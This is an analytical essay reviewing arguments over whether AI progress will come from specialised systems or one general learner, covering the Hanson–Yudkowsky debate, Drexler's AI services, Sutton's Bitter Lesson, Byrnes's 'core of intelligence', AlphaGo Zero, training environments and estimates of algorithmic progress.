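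Szabo replied that "skill at making such choices is itself a specialty", and that being good at it in one field often doesn't help in another. SATzilla supports this. Its features and records are all about satisfiability, so it couldn't choose a method for translating a contract. Szabo expected a great variety of such choosers, and he expected markets, rather than any single mind, to choose among them.

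Szabo also held that by the time anyone built a general AI, specialised programs would already do every task far better, including the choosing and the learning. Another participant objected that general AI might come before people had written all those programs. Szabo claimed only to be more confident of his view than of the opposite one, not to be "highly confident".

The first participant also asked why humans exist if specialists always win, since animals with narrower intelligence should already have taken every niche that humans now occupy. The participant argued that a specialised method beats a general one where it is available, but that specialised methods are hard for both people and evolution to invent. General intelligence therefore succeeds where no specialised method is available. The participant complained that Szabo had not responded to this argument.

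The tool-owner reply seems to me decisive against the market argument as Szabo stated it. A system can lose to a specialist on every task and still direct the specialists, as people have always done with their tools. The general machine's real competitor is the human manager or engineer, who is no better at multiplication than it is. Szabo could still be right that no one system would direct everything, because good choices often depend on local knowledge.

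### AI as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019), an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, imagines a complete collection of specialised AI systems, each providing a service such as translating text, recognising images or designing an engine. A system that performs only one task can still need broad knowledge. A translation service, for example, might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to translate well.

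Drexler also suggested how such a collection could choose among its members. Neural networks can turn descriptions of tasks and services into long lists of numbers, with similar descriptions producing similar lists. The system then picks the service whose list is closest to the task's. Software could already search more than ten million such lists and return a hundred close matches within milliseconds, and the Chinese retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products. Choosing a service this way requires less separate expertise in each field than Szabo supposed, although a close match shows only that the service is relevant, and its answer may still be wrong.

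When no existing service is close enough to the task, a second layer of systems trains a new one, and a third layer does AI research. Drexler concluded that a collection of services that can keep extending itself this way is already general AI, even without a single agent at its centre.

This matters for the reply to Good, because Drexler fully accepted the first premise and still expected recursive self-improvement. Advances in AI make it possible to gradually automate human tasks, including those that make up AI research. Drexler called this the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. Each system involved could be narrow, with one proposing network designs, another testing them and a third writing the code. The whole collection would improve, which makes it less likely that one self-rewriting machine would suddenly take the lead but doesn't slow the collection's progress. In 2019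 people still had to define what the automated systems should search through, and Drexler expected people to keep supplying the fundamental ideas for some time.

### The case for specialisation since 2025

More recent defenders of specialisation argue less about which kind of AI will win and more about which kind people should want. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, focus largely on security and accountability. They count a system as general if outsiders can ask it to do many different tasks, so a large company that delivers one product is specialised, however many accountants and salespeople it employs. They concede that a system may benefit from becoming general, even if others would be wise not to depend on it.

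They also discuss Stein's paradox, a statistical argument against their own position. Suppose a statistician has one noisy measurement of each of ten unrelated quantities, each with an expected squared error of 1. Using the measurements as the estimates gives a total expected error of 10. Shrinking all ten towards zero, by a factor calculated from the whole set, gives a smaller total expected error whatever the true values are. If the true values are all zero, the total falls to 2, and if they are far from zero, the gain almost disappears. Learning about many things together can therefore work better than learning about each separately, even when they are unrelated.

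El-Mhamdi and colleagues answer that the argument leaves out the cost of computing, and that a malicious user can more easily corrupt a pooled dataset. The argument is also limited because only the total error is sure to fall. The error on one particular quantity may rise, so someone who cares only about that quantity may still do better with a specialised method.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that, with limited resources, a system that concentrates on one task should outperform one that works on many. Their main example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and owed its success to a design and training specific to that task. They do not expect one AI to be the best at both predicting protein shapes and folding laundry. Training on several tasks at once can help if the tasks share structure,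 but it can also do harm when they compete for capacity in the same network.

Goldfeder and colleagues allow an exception for a general system that develops specialised parts internally. Some large models already use only a small subset of their internal numbers for each input, and they count this as specialisation. With that exception, the claim is hard to refute, and it no longer rules out one system that is excellent at everything. They propose aiming for an AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, measured by how quickly it picks up new skills. This goal is broader than their title suggests, because it describes a general learner that produces specialists. They accept that methods which make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. On their view, engineers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a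 protein-folding system, but the system will still gain from working only on proteins.

Jiayi Weng, who maintains a library of simulated environments for testing AI, has tried a more direct way of producing specialists. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (a language model that writes, runs and revises software), to write ordinary programs that play games and control simulated robots, without training any neural network. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. An early program scored 387, then got stuck returning the ball along the same path without hitting any more bricks. Codex analysed the replay and added a rule to aim off-centre when the program had not scored for a while, raising the score to 507. A rule for fast, low balls raised it to 839, and adjustments for the last few bricks raised it to 864,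 the highest score possible.

These heuristics are purely domain-specific and would be of no use in another game. Weng attributes their success to cheaper maintenance. Programmers gave up on large sets of hand-written rules because every new rule tended to break an old one, and the upkeep was too expensive. A coding agent can keep testing and repairing the rules for far less money. The same approach raised a simulated four-legged robot's score from 2,291 to more than 6,000, which is comparable with common results from neural networks trained by trial and error.

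The results across 57 Atari games were uneven. In Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long-range planning, one unattended run scored at most 400 points, using a fixed script of 86 moves. Weng also could not imagine an agent writing code that recognises the objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, without a neural network. The approach works best where a program can describe the situation in a few variables and a test quickly shows whether a change has helped.

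*The Anti-Singularity*, a 2026 LessWrong post, treats Weng's experiments as a glimpse of a world without general intelligence. Progress would come piece by piece through trial and error, as in biology, and people would look after many AIs, each adapted to one environment. Several commenters repeated the tool-owner reply. They argued that if the best way to do science is to build many narrow AIs, a more general AI can build and run them, as Codex had just done. The author replied that a central AI would be as confused and error-prone as any bureaucracy, and that simpler agents trading information in markets would be more efficient.

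That answer may turn out to be right about who ends up in control, but it doesn't explain how the specialists are made. Weng's programs also reverse the order Szabo had predicted. The general system, a single language model, came first, and it then wrote the specialised players for all 57 games.

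## The claim that one general learning method is enough

Many researchers expect most useful ability to come from a single general learner, and they point out that the human brain already picks up skill in almost any field. Codex is an example of such a learner. OpenAI did not build it to play Breakout, and its learning method contains nothing about bricks or robots.

### The argument from human evolution

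A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and evolution took roughly five million years to enlarge and rework it. The resulting species has landed on the Moon, although its early ancestors never had to design rockets. Yudkowsky saw this as a huge return on a modest change, achieved by a very poor designer, since natural selection relies on random mutation and cannot plan ahead. Further improvement did not visibly get harder either, as the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier and more ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*. If that is right, returns on improving the brain were not falling steeply over this range, and the reply to Good works only if they fall early and steeply.

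Yudkowsky also argued from the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking on 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking were worth little, evolution would favour the lower energy use and brains would shrink. Over human evolution they grew instead, which suggests that better designs made additional brain tissue more valuable. Similarly, cheaper lighting can lead a household to spend more on light in total. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this argument provides no figure for the return on extra thinking.

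Yudkowsky again relied on reinvestment to get from evolution to FOOM. Natural selection applied fairly steady pressure from outside, whereas an AI that redesigns itself would get better at doing so as it became more capable. This argument assumes that what was easy to evolve will also be easy for engineers and AIs to build. The evolutionary record may also make intelligence look easier to evolve than it is, because there is nobody to study the record on planets where intelligence never evolved. Yudkowsky counted both problems among the questions an analysis would have to settle.

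Critics object that culture explains most of humans' lead over chimpanzees. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and most of what separates modern life from a chimpanzee's came later still. Brains changed little in that time, while knowledge accumulated. Hanson argued in the debate that if you gave some people better-designed brains and left them in a forest without this knowledge, the rest of us would still outcompete them. On this view, our ancestors crossed a threshold when they became able to pass on what they had learned. That can happen only once, so we should not expect a cleverer AI to gain as large a lead over us as we gained over chimpanzees.

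Yudkowsky argued both sides of the objection. Chimpanzees that could share everything they knew would probably still never understand linear algebra, so communication alone cannot explain human abilities. Humans may also be barely past the threshold for sharing knowledge, because they pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, while copies of an AI could transfer them whole. Yudkowsky conceded that going from no sharing to a little might matter more than going from a little to perfect sharing. But if so, it is hard to explain why such large gains followed the printing press, which only made writing cheaper to copy.

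The objection weakens the argument that the size of the human lead shows how much is gained from better brains, but it doesn't support specialised methods. Culture can accumulate only because one kind of brain can learn farming, law or chemistry from other people.

### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton (2019) reached a similar view from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson*. He is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. He argues that, over 70 years of research, general methods that exploit computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin".

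General methods catch up with specialised ones because computing keeps getting cheaper. Suppose that adding human knowledge by hand improves a program as much as ten times the computing power would, and that the price of computing halves every two years. A rival on the same budget who adds no knowledge will catch up in less than seven years. Within a typical research project, adding knowledge gives better results, so researchers keep doing it. They could in principle add knowledge and also use more computing, but Sutton thought that the added knowledge tends to complicate a program until it can no longer make good use of the extra computing.

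In Sutton's first example, the machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Early vision programs looked for edges and simple shapes, while modern networks learn what to look for. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture this complexity.

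Sutton's lesson is about where a system's knowledge should come from, not how many things the system can do. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, ran on chips designed for chess and could play nothing else. A world of specialists, each produced by search and learning, would be consistent with Sutton's history. Goldfeder and colleagues accept much of the lesson but still argue for specialisation.

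### Byrnes and the undiscovered core

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that nobody has found it yet. His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. He thinks the cortex is more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. Even if that is wrong, the design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome. Eight billion people share that design, and any of them can learn industrial design or pilot an unfamiliar robot without anyone redesigning their brain first.

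A rough calculation supports part of this claim. The genome has about three billion letters with four possible values each, or six billion bits. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so even at one bit per connection, the genome could specify fewer than one in ten thousand of them. The rest must come from general rules of growth and from learning. But six billion bits is about 750 megabytes, as much text as a thousand novels. That is small compared with what an adult knows, but it is enough room for thousands of separate specialised methods.

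Byrnes does not think language models have the core. Their ability comes almost entirely from imitating human text, which in his view limits them to roughly what people already know. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no shared language created a new sign language with its own grammar, which a language model that had never seen grammatical text would not do.

Once someone finds the core, Byrnes expects progress to be extremely fast. Training a human-level system might take one gaming graphics card and a thousandth of the compute that companies used for language models in 2022. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years, whereas he reads *AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario of rapid progress, as assuming millions of person-years. He expects superintelligence to follow quickly because such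 a system could not copy human understanding. It would have to develop that understanding itself, and the same process would take it further with more training. Developers could also add neurons, run the system faster and make many copies. For progress to be slower, some bottleneck would have to stop an impressive system from becoming superhuman, and Byrnes cannot think of one.

These figures rest on Byrnes's reading of how the brain computes, and nobody can test them before the discovery. An obvious objection is that someone would have found such a powerful method by now. Byrnes grants that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but gives wheeled suitcases as an example of a simple idea that came late. He also argued that a long search need not end in a complicated answer, using the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was then unsolved. A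 proof found with AI followed in November 2026.

That year's results fit less well with another of Byrnes's expectations, that language models will only ever help research the way search engines and programming libraries do. Claude's work on SAT went well beyond that. However, a new learning method has to be tested in experiments and can't be checked on paper like a mathematical argument.

The break with current AI may also be smaller than Byrnes supposes. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists about six landmark discoveries that led to today's language models, from the neural networks of the 1950s to the long chains of reasoning of 2024. The size of the break depends on how far back in this sequence a new approach branches off. The brain is a neural network, so a successor will very likely use neural networks too. If it also kept most of the later discoveries, much of today's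 software and expertise would carry over, and the change would be less sudden. Other researchers are investing in a larger break. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, favours networks that predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every word or pixel.

### From Go to the mathematical olympiad

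In 2016 the program AlphaGo, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. It had first learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, started from the rules and random play. It learned in a loop:

1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates which moves are good and who is likely to win.
2. A search uses these estimates to look several moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
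3. The program plays whole games against itself this way.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game, which makes the next search stronger.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on expert games. That network was better at predicting human experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day.

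Yudkowsky counted this as a defeat for Hanson, because centuries of human Go knowledge had turned out to be worse than useless. Hanson replied that it was very slight evidence, since he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. The result shows that human knowledge can hold a learner back. But a computer can play millions of games of Go against itself, each with a clear winner, and few other fields allow so much practice with such clear results. When DeepMind moved on to the video game StarCraft II, which has hidden information and far more possible moves, its program began by imitating human players.

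Language models brought a broader test. Most of them use the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translation. Its main operation, attention, lets each item in a sequence draw on the others. In "The trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", the network can give "trophy" a large weight when it processes "it". The operation isn't specific to words, and in 2020 another Google team cut photographs into small squares and fed them to a transformer as if they were words. It matched or beat networks designed for vision when it had enough photographs, but did worse with fewer because it had to learn things about images that engineers had built into the older designs.

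In 2021 OpenAI trained a transformer on public code, and it solved 29 per cent of a set of short programming problems on the first try. OpenAI's GPT-3, a much larger transformer trained mostly on ordinary text, solved none. One architecture was therefore enough for text, images and code, but each field needed its own data, and later models learned all three together.

Mathematics allows a more direct comparison between specialised and general systems. DeepMind entered two specialised programs in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AlphaProof searched for proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to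 three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later, general language models from OpenAI and DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They worked in ordinary English within the contestants' time limit. This is strong evidence against the view that purpose-built programs will win every contest, because mathematics seemed well suited to them. The models still had help specific to mathematics. DeepMind, for instance, had given its model a selection of good solutions to mathematical problems and general advice on olympiad questions.

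General models have since moved from contest problems to open research questions, including some about SAT and algebraic formulas, but their ability remains uneven. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) describes a November test in which the research group gave six models tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, not even Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its capabilities index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

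### Scoring the debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky made many predictions in passing, and readers have since tried to score them.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Closer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc's store of hand-written knowledge a promising start? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Which would come first, AI software or simulations of scanned brains? | Simulations, by a small margin | AI software | Yudkowsky |
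| Could different AI projects easily share improvements? | Yes, as their designs converged | No, their designs differed too much | Hanson |
| How much hardware would human-level AI need? | A vast amount | Perhaps a desktop computer from 2008 | Hanson |
| Would AI need the knowledge that people have accumulated? | Yes, a great deal | Much less, with the right architecture | Disputed |

One reader who went through the whole debate in 2023 judged Hanson slightly ahead, but said other weightings could give anything from a tie to a clear win for him. The last question is difficult because AlphaGo Zero and language models, which train on a large share of everything people have written, support opposite answers.

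Yudkowsky judged the outcome differently. In a 2021 discussion he wrote that reality was "way to the further Eliezer side of Eliezer", because systems with very simple architectures had proved so general. The reader who scored the debate looked for a clear prediction of this by Yudkowsky but found none. Even so, Hanson had expected useful tools to need thousands of small insights, which fits poorly with the transformer's spread from translation to images and code.

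Yudkowsky also conceded that he could now imagine AI reaching human level or beyond just by growing larger, without recursive self-improvement, and staying for a while at levels that were interesting but short of superintelligence. Simple architectures thus made general ability look easier to reach and recursive self-improvement look less necessary.

Others read the same history as evidence that progress comes from small changes and scale. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed GPT-4's lead over GPT-3 to many small improvements rather than a few large ones. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that, at the frontier, differences in training compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance. Among less advanced models, shared progress in methods and each company's own techniques mattered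 considerably more.

A large role for compute favours Hanson over Yudkowsky on hardware, but Sutton would also predict it from a general method. It is weak evidence on whether ability consists of separate tricks, because the extra compute went mainly into making one kind of network learn more.

### Buying skills one field at a time

Defenders of specialisation can answer that language models seem more general than they are, partly because companies have paid to train them on many specific tasks. Since 2024, companies have increasingly trained their models by reinforcement learning in purpose-built environments. The model attempts a task, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For example, the model might have to summarise revenue by region in a copy of a spreadsheet program, and the grader would compare the result with a correct table.

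Barber and Denain learned from 18 people in the industry how these environments are built. Start-ups, data suppliers and the laboratories build them one activity at a time, starting with mathematics and code and moving on to office work such as filing expenses or updating customer records. A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. A faithful copy of a complicated product like the messaging app Slack can cost about $300,000. Simpler copies of websites cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematical tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other skills.

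The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers, argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this spending reveals what the laboratories really believe. People do not go through a special training phase for every program they might one day use, and if models were about to learn on the job as people do, nobody would need to build in skills beforehand. Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compared the practice to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which programmers wrote down experts' rules. Companies now pay experts for worked examples instead. Patel also gives the example of a biologist who must decide whether a dot on a slide is a certain kind of cell. An AI researcher replied that training a network for this would be easy. But every biology laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a human worker can adapt without anybody building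 a new training process.

Some enthusiasts reply that narrow training only has to produce an automated AI researcher, which would then discover how to learn as people do. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn will solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. A commenter on the essay suggested that a large group of AI agents could notice which skills they lack and build environments to teach them. Each skill might take a thousand times as much data as a person needs, but tens of thousands of copies could collect it. The group might then learn new jobs faster than people do, except for those it cannot practise, such as winning a war.

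Patel's argument shows more about how the models currently learn than about the models themselves. Even for an excellent learner, Patel admits, it makes sense to build in a common skill once if millions of copies will use it. Spending on environments is also small compared with spending on general computing, which Barber and Denain estimate at about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development in 2026. Researchers still disagree about how hard it will be to make models learn continually from experience. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees with Patel that the lack of this ability is a major gap. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the problem may be easier than it looks.

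### A compact method with a great deal to learn

Separating the learning method from the learned content resolves part of this dispute. The program that trains a language model can be a few thousand lines long. It produces a list of numbers, 175 billion in the case of GPT-3, which hold what the model has learned about grammar, chemistry, tax law and everything else. Yudkowsky and Sutton are largely right that one general method can learn many subjects, and Hanson is largely right that a capable system needs a great deal of learned content. The training environments that companies buy count as content, because the same kind of network and much the same training procedure work for both spreadsheets and mathematics.

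Improvements also come from both sources. Nanochat, a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, trains a model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, and nanochat's model costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, guessed how this might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
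|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |
| All four multiplied | 600 |

These are rough guesses, but they show how a method can stay simple and general while much of the improvement comes from elsewhere.

Defenders of the general learner can still argue that broad ability does not need a separate mechanism for each field, and nobody can rule out a better learner that needs far less data. Those who favour specialisation can still argue that current models need a great deal of content from each field and do poorly where nobody has supplied it. Szabo's claim that specialists will beat general machines at every task has held up worst, because the best available system for many jobs that involve language or reasoning is now a general one.

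None of this settles whether a compact method would improve itself quickly. Rewriting a few thousand lines takes little time, but testing a new method can require the AI to learn the content again from scratch, so the speed of improvement depends on how much compute and data the method needs. Suppose each new method makes an AI 10 per cent better at finding the next one. If every round takes three months of training, the AI is 46 per cent better after a year. If a round takes two weeks, which is about how long Byrnes expects training to take with his undiscovered core, the AI is about twelve times as good after a year.

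A simple method may also leave little room for improvement. Byrnes suspects that, apart from occasional changes of approach, researchers usually get close to the best a given approach can do fairly soon. If so, finding the core would cause one enormous jump, and rewriting the method afterwards would add less. He expects the new AI to be good at AI research, but thinks this would only shorten an already short transition. His scenario is as sudden as FOOM, but its main cause is the discovery of the core rather than recursive self-improvement.

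AlphaGo Zero's learning method stayed fixed while its play improved through a loop in which each stronger player produced better examples for the next. Go games can always be scored correctly, and the loop took AlphaGo Zero past every human player within days before its progress slowed. Language models can do something similar when they help to write training tasks for their successors. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) points out that some writers call any such feedback recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for strong feedback. In the Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to their own development but expects roughly steady progress. He argues that making a model better at one measurable task is much easier than making it better at everything its users want.

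## How often general algorithmic advances occur

A general algorithmic advance helps with many kinds of task, though it may have little effect on each. A narrower advance can have an enormous effect on one kind of task and none on others. People who call general advances rare usually mean advances that are both general and large, but most historical studies count something else.

| | Large effect | Small effect |
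|---|---|---|
| General scope | The transformer, which spread from translation to images and code | A compiler change that makes most programs 2 per cent faster |
| Narrow scope | A 1971 method for arranging a search tree, which replaced an exponential search | One more rule for choosing the next variable in a SAT solver |

The count also depends on what the new method replaces. The LessWrong post *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a routine in scikit-learn, a popular programming library, that counted how often each English word appeared alongside each French one in translated sentences. With 30,000 words in each language and 100,000 sentences, it checked 900 million word pairs against every sentence, or 90 trillion checks in all. Going through the sentences and counting only the pairs that occur in them takes about 10 million steps, a nine-million-fold gain. A historian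 of algorithms would not count this improvement, because it involves no idea new to computer science. The post also reports thousandfold gains of this sort in several widely used programs. An AI could therefore speed up much existing software without discovering any new algorithm.

### Textbook problems and six fields

The broadest historical survey, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021), covers 113 families of algorithms, where a family is all the exact methods for solving one problem. Sherry and Thompson took the families from 57 textbooks and traced their history through more than 1,137 research papers. They counted an improvement only if it lowered how fast the worst-case running time grows with problem size, for example from *n*² to *n* log *n*. On average, each family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, for a total of 163, or about two a year between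 1940 and 2019.

Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent went from exponential time to something far faster, roughly one such family every five years. For the rest, the value of an improvement depends on the size of the problem. For example, the search for the nearest neighbour of a point went from *n* steps to log *n*, which cuts the work by a factor of about 15 when *n* is 100 and nearly 4 million when *n* is 100 million.

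| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

These yearly rates average out long periods without improvement and occasional large jumps. The jumps have become less common. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 per cent of the algorithm families then known, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had already reached the theoretical optimum, that researchers had already found the easy improvements, or that attention had moved to approximate methods.

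Selection biases these results in both directions. Textbook authors probably prefer problems with a clever solution, which would make progress look faster than it was. The first algorithm in a family is also often a brute-force method that is impractical for large problems, so the next one looks like a big improvement. But the survey leaves out approximate methods and improvements that help only in typical cases, so it misses most of the gains in practical SAT solvers.

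The survey also can't show how general an advance was, because it treats each problem separately. In 1971 Donald Knuth used dynamic programming, which solves small parts of a problem first and reuses the answers, to find the best arrangement of a search tree. The same technique gives the best order for multiplying a chain of matrices. The survey records these as two narrow improvements, though a historian of ideas might treat them as uses of one general method.

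A smaller study, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), found much steadier progress in SAT solvers, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, and Go programs had gained about one handicap stone a year for three decades. Better hardware seemed to account for about half the progress in both games. SAT solvers became 5 to 15 per cent faster each year in competitions, while some integer programming software doubled in speed every year. Across the six fields, the gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware, and most came in small steps.

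The two studies disagree about smoothness partly because they measure different things. Sherry and Thompson measure changes in growth rate, which are jumps by definition, so they could not have found gradual progress. Grace uses chess ratings, which combine the effects of many changes, and a good idea may take several years to reach its full effect, so an important discovery could fail to show up as a jump in her curves.

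Grace warned that her sample probably favours fast progress. People notice a field when it is improving quickly, and several of her sources had picked their examples after the fact to highlight gains from software. For SAT, retrospective surveys showed much faster progress than the competitions, whose organisers had chosen the problems in advance. Developers also concentrate on whatever is easy to measure, so speech recognition may improve faster on a standard recording than in the noisy places where people would like to use it.

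She had collected the figures to learn about an intelligence explosion. She suggested that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in six months to five years, an explosion might take about that long. But she did not think one could simply extrapolate the historical rate, because AIs doing research might be more productive and far more numerous than human researchers.

### How fast AI training has improved

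For AI, researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If efficiency triples in a year, a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute. OpenAI reported in 2020 that matching AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute than it had in 2012, a gain that no single breakthrough explained.

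Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate for text. They collected results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles or a standard collection of news text. A model's error falls as it gets larger and as it trains on more text. To separate this from better methods, they fitted a formula of roughly this form:

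error = *A* / (*N* × *gᵗ*)ᵅ + *B* / (*D* × *hᵗ*)ᵝ

Here *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model, *D* is the amount of training text and *t* is the number of years since a starting date. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The formula treats a year of better methods as if it made the model *g* times larger and the text *h* times longer. Since training compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, efficiency grows by a factor of *g* × *h* a year. If *g* and *h* were both 1.7, efficiency would nearly triple each year.

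In the best fit, the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell almost threefold a year. Ho and colleagues also found that growth in compute contributed more to progress than better methods did. Their formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date, which is false. Laboratories with more compute may also have better methods, and the formula can then count the effect of one as the effect of the other. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, argued that correcting for this could cut the estimate to about a tenth of its value.

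*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested which changes produced the gains. The researchers trained a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to perform equally well. Most of the changes individually cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language work before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

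A gain of 7.9 is a long way from the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues' rate implies for 2012 to 2023. The difference seems to come mainly from scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, the transformer's lead grew from about eightfold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. They extrapolated this trend to the compute that developers used for leading models in 2023:

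| Change | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold |
| A better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7-fold |
| Smaller changes together | 2.6-fold |
| All three multiplied | about 3,360-fold |

On these figures, one general advance did more than everything else combined. Most of its effect appeared after 2017 because developers kept training larger models, not because researchers kept making equally important discoveries. The exact factor is very uncertain because the extrapolation goes about 100,000 times beyond the largest LSTM experiments. Researchers have also tuned LSTMs less carefully than transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap.

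When the value of a change depends on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which algorithm is the baseline. Many transformers now use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each word and roughly halves the compute needed at any size. Suppose a developer discovers nothing more but trains larger models of this type every year. The developer's efficiency appears to grow 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

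A single efficiency figure also leaves out some useful advances. The original transformer needed too much memory to be practical for long documents. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a change from 2019 that fixed this but made the model worse at a given length, and later changes that recovered most of the lost quality. A model that can read a whole book can do new kinds of work, but a test of next-word prediction on short passages doesn't measure that benefit.

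### Better data and later estimates

Some researchers think most of what is called "algorithmic progress" is misnamed. Estimates of it usually include all improvement that growth in compute does not explain. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, which presents Beren Millidge's argument, attributes most of that remainder to better training data. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages. They now select and rewrite text, and have stronger models produce examples of the tasks they care about. In one early case, a small model trained on a larger model's outputs kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities and took 3 per cent of the larger model's compute to train.

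Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by combining published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They trained small models on the combinations and gave them ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. At the largest budget, the newest text was worth a 12-fold increase in compute, and the newest recipe a 3.7-fold increase. Using both was worth about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, which is far less than the 44-fold gain from multiplying the two factors.

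The experiment may exaggerate the importance of data for large models. A small model has limited capacity, so it gains a lot from carefully selected text, while a large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text. Patel and Han also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible. Runs used to break down as models grew, and a test on small models cannot detect the benefit of preventing this. Most of the text collections were also different selections from the same web crawl, so this source of progress will eventually run out unless developers can create good new data.

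Estimates for the whole training process tend to be higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews several, including one by Aaron Scher and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and gives a best guess of tenfold a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, extrapolated to leading models | 2.1 | – |
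| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pretraining | 3 | 2–40 |
| Scher | Mostly pretraining | 20 | 2–200 |
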